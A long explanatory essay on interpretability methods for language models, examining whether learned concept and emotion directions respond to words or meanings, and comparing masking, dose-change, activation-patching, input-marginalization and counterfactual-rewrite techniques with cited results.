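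The results on real text don't settle whether the vectors detect words or concepts. Scherbakov and colleagues searched chats and web pages for passages with high scores and asked gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, whether the highest-scoring spans expressed the concept. It judged that at least one span clearly did in about half of the candidate passages. However, they instructed it to accept a span if either its wording or its meaning matched, so a pure word detector could have done well. Detections were often near words related to the concept, such as apologies for admitting error and the language of kindness for compassion. Either a word detector or a concept detector could produce this pattern, because people usually use such words when they express the concept.

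Adding the vectors to the model's activations gives clearer evidence that they are linked to vocabulary. For each of 20 concepts, the researchers listed the 20 words most typical of its stories, leaving out common function words, and counted them in Qwen3-8B's answers. These words made up 1.87 percent of the words in normal answers and 3.99 percent under the strongest steering, and their share rose for every concept. This makes it unlikely that the vectors are independent of vocabulary, but it doesn't show that they represent only vocabulary, because a vector for a concept should also make its words more common.

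### Do the model's layers suppress words more than concepts?

Scherbakov and colleagues support their conclusion with a second result. They pushed activations a short way along a chosen direction and measured how much of the push the next feed-forward block cancelled. At block 10 of Qwen3-8B, it cancelled about a third of a push along directions built from marker words (a gain of −0.33 to −0.34), but only about a sixth along whole-concept directions (−0.16 to −0.19). If the middle layers suppress vocabulary and preserve concepts, a direction that remains after them is more likely to represent a concept.

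But the same block also cancelled a third of a push along random directions, which have no associated vocabulary. The researchers' follow-up suggests a simpler explanation. The blocks cancel less along directions in which activations already vary a lot from token to token, and activations vary more along concept vectors than along marker-word directions. The follow-up also compared concept vectors with principal axes, which are directions computed from the spread of the activations without reference to any concept. In the middle blocks, the gain for a concept vector was within 0.004 of the gain for a principal axis with similar variance. The cancellation result is therefore weak evidence about meaning.

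### Emotion vectors from stories that never name the emotion

Another way to handle an obvious word is to leave it out of the stories from the start. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The researchers instructed it never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances.

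Each vector is the average activation for one emotion minus the average over all emotions. The raw vectors sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers found the main directions in which activations varied across emotionally neutral dialogues and removed them from the vectors. They still expect the vectors to reflect some quirks of the stories. Scherbakov and colleagues add that subtracting an average over many emotions makes a vector's meaning depend on which emotions are included. Most of the others in such a list are negative, so a vector for calm largely measures how positive a text is.

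Leaving a word out while writing has a clear advantage over masking, because it doesn't damage the text. But the writer then has to use other words, some of which recur across samples. In two of the five published samples for "nervous", a character wipes their palms on their jeans, and three of the five for "calm" contain the word "steady".

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, measured how much such words could explain. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories from the same prompt, checked 300 by hand, and found that none of the 300 used its own emotion word. Hollowell then built two sets of emotion vectors for Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, one from its activations at layer 31 and another from its input embeddings, before any layer has run.

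The vectors from the embeddings and those from layer 31 arranged the emotions in much the same way. The cosines between all pairs of emotions had a similarity of 0.88 across the two sets. "Afraid" and "scared", for example, had a cosine of 0.96 in the embeddings and 0.99 at layer 31. The main exception was arousal, the difference between agitated and quiet emotions. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 at layer 31. Much of the structure was therefore available from the words alone, as Barenholtz also found with static word vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues had expected this, and describe the arrangement as a sanity check.

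A vector's score can be highest at a token other than the word it responds to, because a word's effect can appear at later tokens. Hollowell found that even in documents containing the vector's own emotion word, the score peaked on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. At least 52 percent of the vectors peaked on tokens that express no concept by themselves. These results don't rule out the emotion word as the cause of the peaks. Scherbakov and colleagues found that from block 7 of Qwen3-8B onwards, punctuation separated the two sides of a concept more clearly than content words did.

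### Testing emotions with new texts

*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that a detector of an emotion and a detector of its name make the same predictions when the emotion and its name always appear together. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) separated them with 96 short scenes written without emotion words. A scene about grief describes a table set for two, one untouched plate, a photograph and an urn. Each of eight emotions appears in three kinds of situation. Grief, for instance, also follows the end of a career or a relationship.

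In six models with one to nine billion parameters, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones with an AUROC of 1.000. Telling the eight emotions apart was harder, with an AUROC 1 to 7 percent lower than on texts with emotion words, and the drop was smaller in larger models. Keeman takes the results to refute the idea that such probes only spot keywords. They do refute it for the names of emotions, but a probe could still respond to words like "urn". Using three situations per emotion makes this harder.

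Sofroniew and colleagues also tested prompts that contain the emotion word without the emotion, by comparing a user who reports feeling something with one who reports not feeling it. In early layers, the emotion's vector responded to the word in both cases. By the late layers, its score was still high when the user reported the emotion but close to zero when the user reported not feeling it. Whether a vector responds to a word or to the sentence's meaning can thus depend on the layer, which is one more reason not to assume that a masking result from one layer holds in another.

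### Changing only the dose

A stronger test keeps almost all of the words and changes the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote sentences containing a number, such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and varied the number from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The emotion vectors' scores at the last token before the model's reply changed with the dose.

In one version, examined layer by layer, the user says they feel great and all their pain is gone after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, and asks for help getting more. The two prompts differ by one digit. At that digit, the early layers showed no systematic difference. In the late layers, the score for "terrified" was higher with the larger dose, most clearly at the last token before the reply. The cheerful wording can't explain this, because it is the same in both prompts.

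Changing the dose avoids several problems of masking. Both versions are ordinary sentences of the same length and grammar that differ only in the number, so there is no damaged text to correct for. We can also predict a rise that should continue as the dose grows, whereas with masking we can predict only a fall.

Scherbakov and colleagues tested whether a larger number alone raises the score, using their own concept vectors in Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and gemma-2-9b. They varied the amount of Tylenol from 1,000 to 9,000 mg, ibuprofen from 100 to 19,200 mg, and cough syrup from 100 to 900 ml. In the control, the user had walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps, felt great and wanted to do more. The numbers are the same as for Tylenol, but 9,000 steps are harmless. In all three models, scores on the vectors they selected rose with the amount of each drug and barely changed with the number of steps.

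The comparison between Tylenol and steps can be written as one quantity:

I = [s(9,000 mg) − s(1,000 mg)] − [s(9,000 steps) − s(1,000 steps)]

This is the interaction term from the apology example, with the number and the thing counted as the two cues. A positive value means the effect of the number depends on what it counts. Masking only "Tylenol" or only the number cannot show this, because the score would also fall if each added a fixed amount.

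However, the way Scherbakov and colleagues selected their vectors weakens the result. For each of the 1,036 vectors, they averaged the rise over the three drugs and subtracted the change for steps. They then showed the two highest-scoring vectors for each model. This procedure selects for a large response to the drugs and a small one to steps. They compared the selected vectors with a single random direction, but the best of 1,036 random directions would have been a fairer comparison. Selecting the vectors on Tylenol and testing them on the other two drugs would remove most of the problem. The original test is less open to this objection, because the name "terrified" already implies which way the score should move.

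The dose test also doesn't rule out every kind of word association. Texts that mention 8,000 mg of Tylenol are probably often about overdoses, so a model could have learned to connect that drug and dose with alarming language without inferring that the user is in danger. Testing three drugs at a range of doses makes this less likely, especially for amounts people rarely write about.

It is also unclear what the rising score measures. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that vectors from emotion stories cannot separate an emotion from the situations that usually produce it. A large dose of Tylenol makes fear more appropriate, but it also makes the situation more dangerous and the reply more likely to include a warning. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the rise during the user's message as the model's assessment of the situation, since the user expresses no fear. They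 describe the rise just before the reply as consistent with preparing a concerned answer. Changing a different number could help separate these explanations. A person about to give a first speech has more to fear from 5,000 listeners than from five, but is in no more physical danger. If the "terrified" score still rose with the size of the audience, danger to health could not be the whole explanation.

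## When masked text no longer resembles normal text

Masking a word, unlike changing the dose in a sentence, usually doesn't leave an ordinary sentence. The masked text then lies outside the distribution of texts that the model learned from, so the model's response may have little to do with how it processes normal text. This is the distribution problem. Much of the early evidence comes from text classifiers from 2018 to 2021, which were far smaller than current language models and did one task each.

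### Classifiers that kept their answers without the question

Leave-one-out attribution treats a word as unimportant if removing it barely changes a classifier's confidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested what happens when all such words are removed, using a procedure called input reduction. It removes the least important word, recalculates the importance of the rest, and repeats for as long as the classifier's answer stays the same. The words that remain should be the important ones.

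They tried this on three classifiers. One answered questions about a paragraph, one predicted whether a second sentence followed from or contradicted a first, and one answered questions about a picture. The researchers shortened only the question or the second sentence.

| Task | Original text | What remained | Confidence before and after | Average length left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? (7 words) | did | 0.78, 0.91 | 2.27 words |
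| Sentence pairs | Two man is dancing on the street (7 words) | dancing | 0.98, 0.71 | 1.50 words |
| Questions about a picture | What color is the flower? (5 words) | flower? | 0.83, 0.82 | 2.30 words |

By contrast, people's score on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 when they saw only the shortened versions. When asked to choose between a shortened question and one with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

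The process went wrong on the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", which was asked about a paragraph describing where two football teams had practised. It removed "Broncos" first. Without that word, nobody can tell which team the question is about, yet the classifier's confidence stayed near 0.9. Feng and colleagues blame the classifier rather than the attribution method, which had correctly shown that the classifier hardly used the word.

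Attributions also changed abruptly as the text got shorter. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one unimportant word was removed. An attribution measured on partly masked text may therefore not hold for the full text. This is another problem for Shapley values, which average over heavily masked versions of the text.

The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in the classifiers, which had never been trained to be unsure about fragments. When they trained the classifiers further to give uncertain answers on the shortened examples, the average number of words left rose to 4.97, 2.20 and 2.87, and accuracy on normal examples hardly changed. Training on randomly shortened examples did not help.

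When a researcher finds a direction from complete deceptive and honest stories, nothing ensures that its score will be neutral on fragments. The score can therefore stay high after masking even if the remaining words don't express deception.

### Explanations that depend on accidents of training

The usual objection to masking was that, when confidence falls, nobody can tell whether missing information or unfamiliar input caused the fall. In 2021, Hase and colleagues rejected this argument for a single trained model, because the researcher knows that replacing the word changed the output. Their own objection was that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned about the word from its data, but on unfamiliar input the output also depends on things the data did not determine, such as the random starting weights and the order of the training examples.

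Their example is a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word always leaves the same input, the mask symbol, so the attribution of a word w is:

a(w) = f(w) − f(mask symbol)

The dictionary does not contain the mask symbol, so the training examples don't determine f(mask symbol). Suppose two training runs produce classifiers that both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask symbol 0.90 and the other gives it 0.20. The attribution of "awful" is then 0.05 for the first classifier and 0.75 for the second, even if both give the same output for every word in the dictionary.

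Gradient-based attributions, which need no masking, can also vary in this way. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) argues that their tendency to favour certain words or positions can come from a combination of the attribution method, the type of model and the random seed. It also found that a more modern model is not necessarily less biased.

Hase and colleagues propose solving this problem by training the classifier on masked text too. For each training example, they added a copy with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens visible. They then masked random tokens in test examples and used accuracy as a sign of how well the classifier handled masked text. For BERT classifying sentence pairs, the extra training raised accuracy on masked text by up to 22.9 percentage points and nearly removed the differences between masking methods. Accuracy on normal text fell by 0.7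 points on average across six data sets.

Without the extra training, the choice of mask mattered a lot. The mask symbol and blocked attention did best, and zeroed embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than the mask symbol.

The training also changed how important the chosen words appeared to be. One common test removes the words that an explanation selects and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls. With one way of selecting words, the fall was smaller on every data set for classifiers trained on masked text. It was 24.16 points smaller on a set of yes-or-no questions, but less than 3 points smaller on the sentence pairs. Some of the original fall was probably a reaction to strange input. But the difference doesn't measure that effect alone, because a classifier trained to find the label from 5 percent of the tokens has also learned to use redundant cues, which makes any particular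 word less necessary.

The two remedies also train models to respond differently to missing words. Feng and colleagues trained models to give uncertain predictions, while Hase and colleagues trained them to predict the original label. Either method can make masked text familiar to a model, but what a missing word means to the model then depends partly on which training target the researchers chose.

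Neither remedy is easy to apply to learned directions. Training a language model on masked text changes its activations, so the researcher would have to find the direction again in the changed model. Adding masked texts to a probe's training examples takes less compute and doesn't change the language model, but it produces a different probe. To learn what an existing detector responds to, the researcher needs a mask that works without retraining.

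### Scores that fall under any mask

Some measures fall no matter which words the researcher hides. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, first released in 2025, contains a clear example, the brain-alignment score. Its brain data came from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel in a scanner, one word every half second. The researchers ran the chapter through language models with one to two billion parameters and used linear regression to predict the activity in each small volume of brain from the models' activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity. Each prediction is a weighted sum of activations, so it works much like a score on a learned direction.

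To mask a word, the researchers replaced it with another word from the same chapter. They compared three conditions:

- They replaced the words with the highest attributions with random words.
- They replaced the same high-attribution words with words of the same part of speech.
- They replaced randomly chosen words with words of the same part of speech.

The first two conditions substantially harmed next-word prediction, and the third harmed it very little. Brain alignment fell strongly in all three. Replacing the high-attribution words lowered alignment at least as much as replacing random words, so the attributions did contain some information, but much of the fall occurred whichever words were replaced.

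According to the study, brain alignment draws on meaning spread over many words, whereas next-word prediction relies more on a few nearby ones. The more words a measure depends on, the more likely a random mask is to change some of them. Suppose we replace 5 percent of the words at random. If a measure depends on five particular words, the chance that all five stay unchanged is 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. If it depends on 200 words, about ten of them will change, and the chance that all stay unchanged is less than one in 25,000.

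Correlations have an extra weakness. Suppose the replacements leave the average prediction unchanged but add a random disturbance, unrelated to the brain activity, whose variance is ν times that of the original predictions. The correlation r then becomes:

r′ = r / √(1 + ν)

When ν = 1, the correlation falls by 29 percent even though the predictions have not shifted in any particular direction. The researchers also fitted the regression to activations from intact text, and masked text produces activations with a different distribution. The experiment does not separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of lost meaning. It also measures harm to next-word prediction as a percentage rise in error and harm to brain alignment as a fall in correlation, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable.

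As with brain alignment, we should expect a direction's score late in a text to change when any words are masked. The last token before a model's reply can draw on every earlier word, and the concept-vector measurements showed that in the middle layers a token's score follows the preceding text more closely than the token itself. A fall in the score after masking "sorry" is therefore weak evidence about "sorry" until the researcher has compared it with the fall after masking other words.

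Comparing with a random mask can still mislead, because the concept may be spread over so much of the text that the random mask removes some of it too. It helps to repeat the random masking many times with one hidden word, then two, then five, and record how much the direction's score typically falls each time. If the marker words matter, masking them should lower the score more than masking nearly all random selections of the same number of words.

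### What is different in models that write from left to right

BERT has a mask symbol because it learned largely by filling in masked words. Models that generate text from left to right, usually called decoder-only models, have no such symbol, so researchers have to use substitutes. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) replaces words in a question with the padding token, *DMDIntel* (2026) uses whitespace characters, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses the string "UNKWORDS". Each substitute may have side effects. Padding normally fills out short texts in a batch, where the model ignores it, so its embedding may have had almost no training. Runs of spaces are common in computer code and tables. "UNKWORDS" probably splits into several tokens, so hiding a word may make the text longer.

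Deleting words avoids strange symbols but changes the remaining text. Many tokenizers use different tokens for a word at the start of a text and the same word after a space, so deleting the first word can change the token for the second. Deletion also brings the words on either side of the gap closer together, and models use the distances between words when they compute attention.

Any mask can affect every later token. Suppose the disturbance from masking one token in a 200-token text lowers the score by 0.05 at that token and at every later one. Masking token 10 then affects 191 positions and lowers the mean score by 0.048, while masking token 190 affects 11 positions and lowers it by 0.003. Token 10 appears about 17 times as important as token 190 only because it comes earlier.

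Mean pooling adds another problem because masked positions still produce activations, which enter the average. *What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a classifier for DNA sequences. The classifier should have given each class about the same probability when the entire sequence was masked, but it did not, so the researchers had to apply the mask again just before averaging. Their model was not a decoder-only language model, but any mean-pooled score can have this problem. A simple precaution is to leave the masked positions out of the average for both the original and the masked text.

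Blocking attention to the hidden token keeps the other tokens and their positions the same. But the attention weights at each position add up to 1, so the hidden token's share goes to other tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) distinguishes two versions of a masking test. In one, the model recomputes its attention for the masked text. In the other, the researcher keeps the attention weights from the original text, so the output changes mainly because the hidden words' content is gone. Running both on a learned direction would show how much of a drop in its activation comes from redirected attention. But the fixed version isn't a neutral standard, because a model in normal use never combines one text's attention weights with another text's content.

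Huang and Chan also found that common tests can favour an attribution method just because it leaves more words visible. They rescale the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. Their finding is another reason for a control mask to hide as many tokens as the marker mask does.

### How much the choice of mask changes the result

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual masked film-review sentences are to Gemma-2b, a small decoder-only model. They counted a masked sentence as off-distribution if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99 percent of the original sentences. They tested the general instruction-following version and one trained further on the review task, and used three attribution methods to choose which words to hide.

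| Way of hiding words | Off-distribution, general model | Off-distribution, task-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 19.9–81.4% | 0.3–2.3% |
| "Unknown word" symbol | 97.3–99.8% | 0.6–1.8% |
| Mask symbol | 93.3–98.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |

The same kind of masking was almost always abnormal for one version and almost never for the other. Masking results from task-trained classifiers are therefore a poor guide to general-purpose models, where researchers usually look for learned directions. The wide range for deletion also confirms that the choice of hidden words can greatly affect how abnormal the text becomes. These figures don't show how far any particular score would move, because a rare symbol makes a text unlikely even if a given direction doesn't respond to it.

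It is hard to judge which mask comes closest to true absence, because there is usually no example of true absence to compare it with. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) had such an example because they tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and could leave the picture out. They compared the model's answer probabilities without the picture to those it gave when the picture was hidden in each of six ways. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Blocking attention came closest to leaving the picture out, with a divergence of 0.37. Replacing the picture's tokens with an average embedding or a padding embedding gave 1.38 and 1.45, and black, grey or blurred pictures gave 2.72 to 3.27.

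They then used each method to compute a Shapley-based score for how much the text, rather than the picture, drives an answer. The average score over 100 questions ranged from −0.33 to −0.61, depending on the method. For questions that the model answered wrongly, the average was positive with three methods and negative with the other three. But the ranking of the questions by score hardly changed, and its correlation with the ranking under blocked attention was 0.95 to 0.99.

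For a learned direction, this suggests that comparing how much two texts' scores depend on their marker words is safer than claiming that those words account for, say, 60 percent of a score. The evidence is indirect, because most of the six methods differed only in how they hid the picture, and the stable ranking was of whole questions rather than words within a text.

Masking can also push a model consistently towards one answer, which Sridhar and colleagues call missingness bias. In their main illustration, hiding irrelevant parts of a brain scan changed a classifier's answer from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model gives each answer on masked and on normal inputs. To correct it, they leave the model alone and adjust its outputs z with a fitted linear formula:

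z′ = Wz + b

Sridhar and colleagues choose W and b to recover the model's original answers from masked inputs, fitting a separate correction for each fraction of words masked. This reduced the bias across images, tables and text, including medical questions put to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and often worked better than retraining. They conclude that the bias is often a superficial feature of the outputs.

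For a single score, the same correction would need only a slope and an intercept. But if a researcher fitted it on texts with their marker words masked, it would restore the original scores and erase the fall that the experiment should measure. It makes more sense to fit it on randomly masked texts and then apply it to the scores of the marker-masked texts. The corrected scores then show only the fall beyond that expected from hiding so many words, as a comparison with a control mask does. Texts without the concept provide another check, because if masking them changes their average score, the change cannot come from losing the concept.

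### Advice from activation patching

Researchers face the same choice of how to corrupt a text when they use activation patching to find which parts of a model are responsible for an answer. They run the model on a clean prompt and on a corrupted one, then run the corrupted prompt again with one part's activation copied from the clean run. If the right answer returns, that part matters for the answer. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared two ways of corrupting the prompt. One adds strong random noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other replaces those words with similar ones of the same token length, so "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

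The two methods often pointed to different parts of the model. For factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak with matched replacement. A possible explanation comes from a second experiment, which used sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads find the right name and copy it. On clean sentences, these heads gave that name 0.58 of their attention on average.

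Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, and the heads correctly shifted their attention to "John". When noise was used instead, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. The noise removed the information but also disturbed the mechanism that uses it. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are illusory. They recommend matched replacement whenever possible, with noise as an alternative when no similar word of the right length exists.

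The amount of noise is also hard to set correctly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that with slightly less noise, the model can still recover the right answer. Matched replacement has a different limit. The same guide gives the example of changing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" to "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing the two prompts can find the parts of the model that deal with which leader it is, but not the parts that recognise that the answer is a country, because those parts do the same thing for both prompts.

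Replacing "apologised" with "complained" in "She apologised about the mistake" leaves a normal sentence, and a fall in the score shows that the direction distinguishes the two sentences. If the score stays the same, the direction may still respond to something they share, such as a person speaking about a mistake. The replacement has to differ from the original word in the property the researcher wants to test.

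### When a response to broken text is still evidence

One could object that a model's behaviour on strange text is still its own behaviour. This objection holds when the question is about the strange text itself. The question-answering classifier did give a confident answer to "did", and a user who sent an incomplete question could have received one too. If a deception detector will read redacted documents or badly scanned pages, its developers need to know how it scores text with missing words. The same is true if someone might feed it gibberish to change its score.

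The fact that a model produced a certain response to masked text isn't enough to make that response an explanation of its score on normal text. This explanation assumes that the masked version is the same text without the word's information, but the model may be responding to how unusual the masked text is instead of to the missing information.

Whether a mask is strange also depends on the model. Large language models are trained on a lot of imperfect text, including typing errors and fill-in-the-blank exercises, so "She ____ for the mistake" may be closer to their training text than a sentence with a padding token in the middle. But the blank may also make the sentence look like a test question, so it would be a poor choice for studying a direction that is supposed to detect tests.

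Trying several masks can show whether the strangeness of masked text affects the score. Deletion, blocked attention and a matched replacement disturb a text in different ways. If all three lower the score by about 0.2, the cause is more likely to be the loss of the word than three separate side effects that happen to be equal. If they lower it by 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, the choice of mask itself has a large effect, and none of these numbers can be taken as the word's contribution.

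## Replacing masked words with plausible ones

Masking can mislead because it leaves strange text. Filling the gap with an ordinary word is an obvious remedy, but any single replacement adds its own meaning, as "goodbye" does when it replaces "sorry". In 2020, two groups tried to solve this by averaging over many likely replacements. Their methods for explaining small text classifiers are now mainly of historical interest, but their main flaw also affects this way of interpreting a learned direction.

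### Averaging over likely replacements

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT, which can guess a missing word from the words on both sides of it. For each word in a text, their method has four steps:

1. Hide the word behind BERT's mask symbol, and let BERT give every token in its vocabulary a probability of belonging there.
2. Put each candidate into the text in turn, and run the classifier on the result.
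3. Average the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the candidate's probability.
4. Compare this average with the output for the original text.

Only BERT receives the mask symbol, never the classifier under study.

Let p(x) be the classifier's probability for its answer and q(u) BERT's probability for the candidate u. Kim and colleagues then define the attribution of the word w as:

a(w) = log₂ odds(p(x)) − log₂ odds(Σ q(u) p(x with u)), where odds(p) = p / (1 − p)

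The score on a learned direction is not a probability, so the natural version for a direction is a plain difference:

a(w) = s(x) − Σ q(u) s(x with u in place of w)

One of their examples is the film review "It's also, clearly, great fun", which a classifier rated positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered this to 0.890, a fall of 2.5 in log₂ odds, so the comma seemed to matter. The probability was 0.977 when "a" replaced the comma and 0.457 when "not" did, but BERT gave "not" a probability of 0.002, so that candidate barely affects the average.

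BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, so trying every token as a replacement would take 30,522 runs of the classifier for each word. Ignoring candidates with a probability below 1 in 100,000 left 791 on average, and the resulting attributions correlated at 0.9999 with those from the full calculation. Words that people had labelled as neutral received an average attribution of 0.053 when plausible words replaced them, compared with 0.175 when a padding token did.

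A few months earlier, *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) had described a similar method, which draws 100 replacements per word from BERT and uses the plain difference in probability. In the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", this method gave "forced" a high attribution, while deletion did not. BERT's replacements for "forced" included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", each of which made the classifier label the review positive. Some of the attribution therefore came from the praise BERT inserted rather than from losing the meaning of "forced".

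Harbecke and Alt also computed the standard deviation of the outputs across replacements. This is worth reporting for directions too, because a large standard deviation suggests that the average combines very different sentences.

### An evaluation that favoured the method

Kim and colleagues tested their attributions by replacing the highest-ranked words one after another and measuring how quickly the classifier lost confidence. They took the replacements from BERT to avoid creating strange text. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this test hides words in the same way as the attribution method it evaluates. They reran the test, deleting words instead of replacing them, and added an attribution method that also deletes words. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

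| Data | How the test hides words | Input marginalization | Attribution by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Film reviews | BERT's guess | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT's guess | 0.282 | 0.333 |

Each method scored better when the test hid words the same way the method did. Pham and colleagues then used four tests without this bias, and across all six tests and three data sets they found no evidence that input marginalization was better than deletion.

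In one test, the researchers removed the highest-ranked words from all the texts, trained new classifiers on what remained and measured their accuracy, which should be low if the important words are gone. After they removed 10 percent of the words, accuracy was 74.6 percent with the deletion ranking and 76.2 percent with input marginalization. The other five comparisons of this kind showed no significant difference. In another test, the researchers compared the attributions with words that people had marked as important. Deletion matched the marked words better overall, most clearly on texts of about 300 tokens, where its F1 score was 0.23, compared with 0.09 for input marginalization.

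Part of the explanation is that deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 percentage points, so a better replacement could improve little. The case for plain deletion is weaker for learned directions in general-purpose models, because Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found that shortened sentences are abnormal inputs for these models far more often than for the classifiers.

Plausible replacements helped more when many words were missing. LIME, an attribution method that hides about half of the words at a time, lowered accuracy by 16 to 26 points when it deleted them. Filling the gaps with BERT's guesses gave slightly better attributions in every test that involved training new classifiers, though the attributions did not agree better with people. Plausible replacements could therefore be more useful for Shapley values, or for masking 60 words throughout a collection of stories,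 than for hiding one word.

### Predictable words get almost no credit

The main flaw of input marginalization is that BERT can put the original word back. Suppose a text scores 1 with the word "sorry" and 0 with any other word in its place. If BERT restores "sorry" with a probability of 0.9, the average score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The attribution to "sorry" is then only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, even though the score depends entirely on that word.

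In general, let q be the probability of the original word and m the average score with other words, weighted by their probabilities. The attribution is then:

a(w) = (1 − q)(s(x) − m)

The first factor measures how hard the word is to guess, and the second measures how much the score depends on it. A surprising word with a weak effect can therefore outrank a predictable word with a strong one. If replacing "unexpectedly" lowers the score by 0.2 and BERT predicts the word with a probability of only 0.05, its attribution is 0.19, almost twice that of "sorry".

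Pham and colleagues found that BERT's first guess was the original word 49 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the data set, and that BERT gave the word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86 in those cases. When the original word has a probability of 0.81, the classifier's output can fall by at most 0.19. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The attribution of "hot" stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the weights of the classifier's last layer three times, so it contained almost no information about the classifier.

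The choice of infilling model matters for the same reason. Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and used it to explain the same classifier again. In their examples, the attribution of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007 and that of "movie" from 0.631 to 0.321. They considered this an improvement because neither word expresses an opinion. But a model trained on film reviews is also better at guessing "film", which lowers the word's attribution whether or not the classifier uses the word.

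Marker words are easier to guess in texts about the concept. In a story about someone admitting an error, for example, the other sentences make "sorry" a likely replacement for itself. Marker words may therefore get the lowest attributions in the texts where the concept is clearest.

One correction leaves the original word out of the average, which raises the attribution in the "sorry" example from 0.1 to 1. Pham and colleagues object that if BERT is almost certain of the original word, every other candidate is implausible and the text becomes strange again. The next most likely word after "hot", for example, was "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. The objection is weaker when the original word has a probability of 0.9, because the other candidates still share the remaining 0.1.

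It also helps to look at the score for each replacement separately, because the average hides differences that show what the direction detects. Suppose BERT suggests "apologetic" and "angry" for "sorry" in "She was sorry about the mistake". A direction that detects the word "sorry" would give both new sentences a low score, while one that detects regret would give a high score to the sentence with "apologetic" and a low score to the one with "angry".

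### Rewriting the whole text

Replacing one word may not be enough to remove a concept from a story, because several sentences may need to change. A large language model can rewrite the whole text and keep it fluent. The result is a counterfactual, a version of the text as it might have been without the concept.

However, language models tend to change more than they are told to. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4o to change only one property of a text, but it nearly always corrected typing errors too. If the text was a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, discusses their known bias towards longer text and a more positive tone, and warns that the more positive tone could even turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. Since many concept vectors partly measure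 how good or bad things are, a more positive rewrite could change the score on many of them at once.

### Comparing a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite

Reber and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the text twice. They developed this method for reward models, which score how good a chatbot's answer is and help to train chatbots. It also applies to learned directions, because they too turn a text into a number.

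Start with a text x that has the property. Let x₀ be a rewrite without the property, and let x₀₁ be a rewrite of x₀ that puts the property back. The two ways to estimate the property's effect are:

single rewrite: s(x) − s(x₀)

double rewrite: s(x₀₁) − s(x₀)

If the language model corrects typing errors whenever it rewrites a text, x may have many errors that x₀ lacks. The first formula counts this difference as part of the property's effect. The second formula compares two texts that the language model has rewritten, so neither has errors. For texts that lack the property, the language model first adds it and then removes it.

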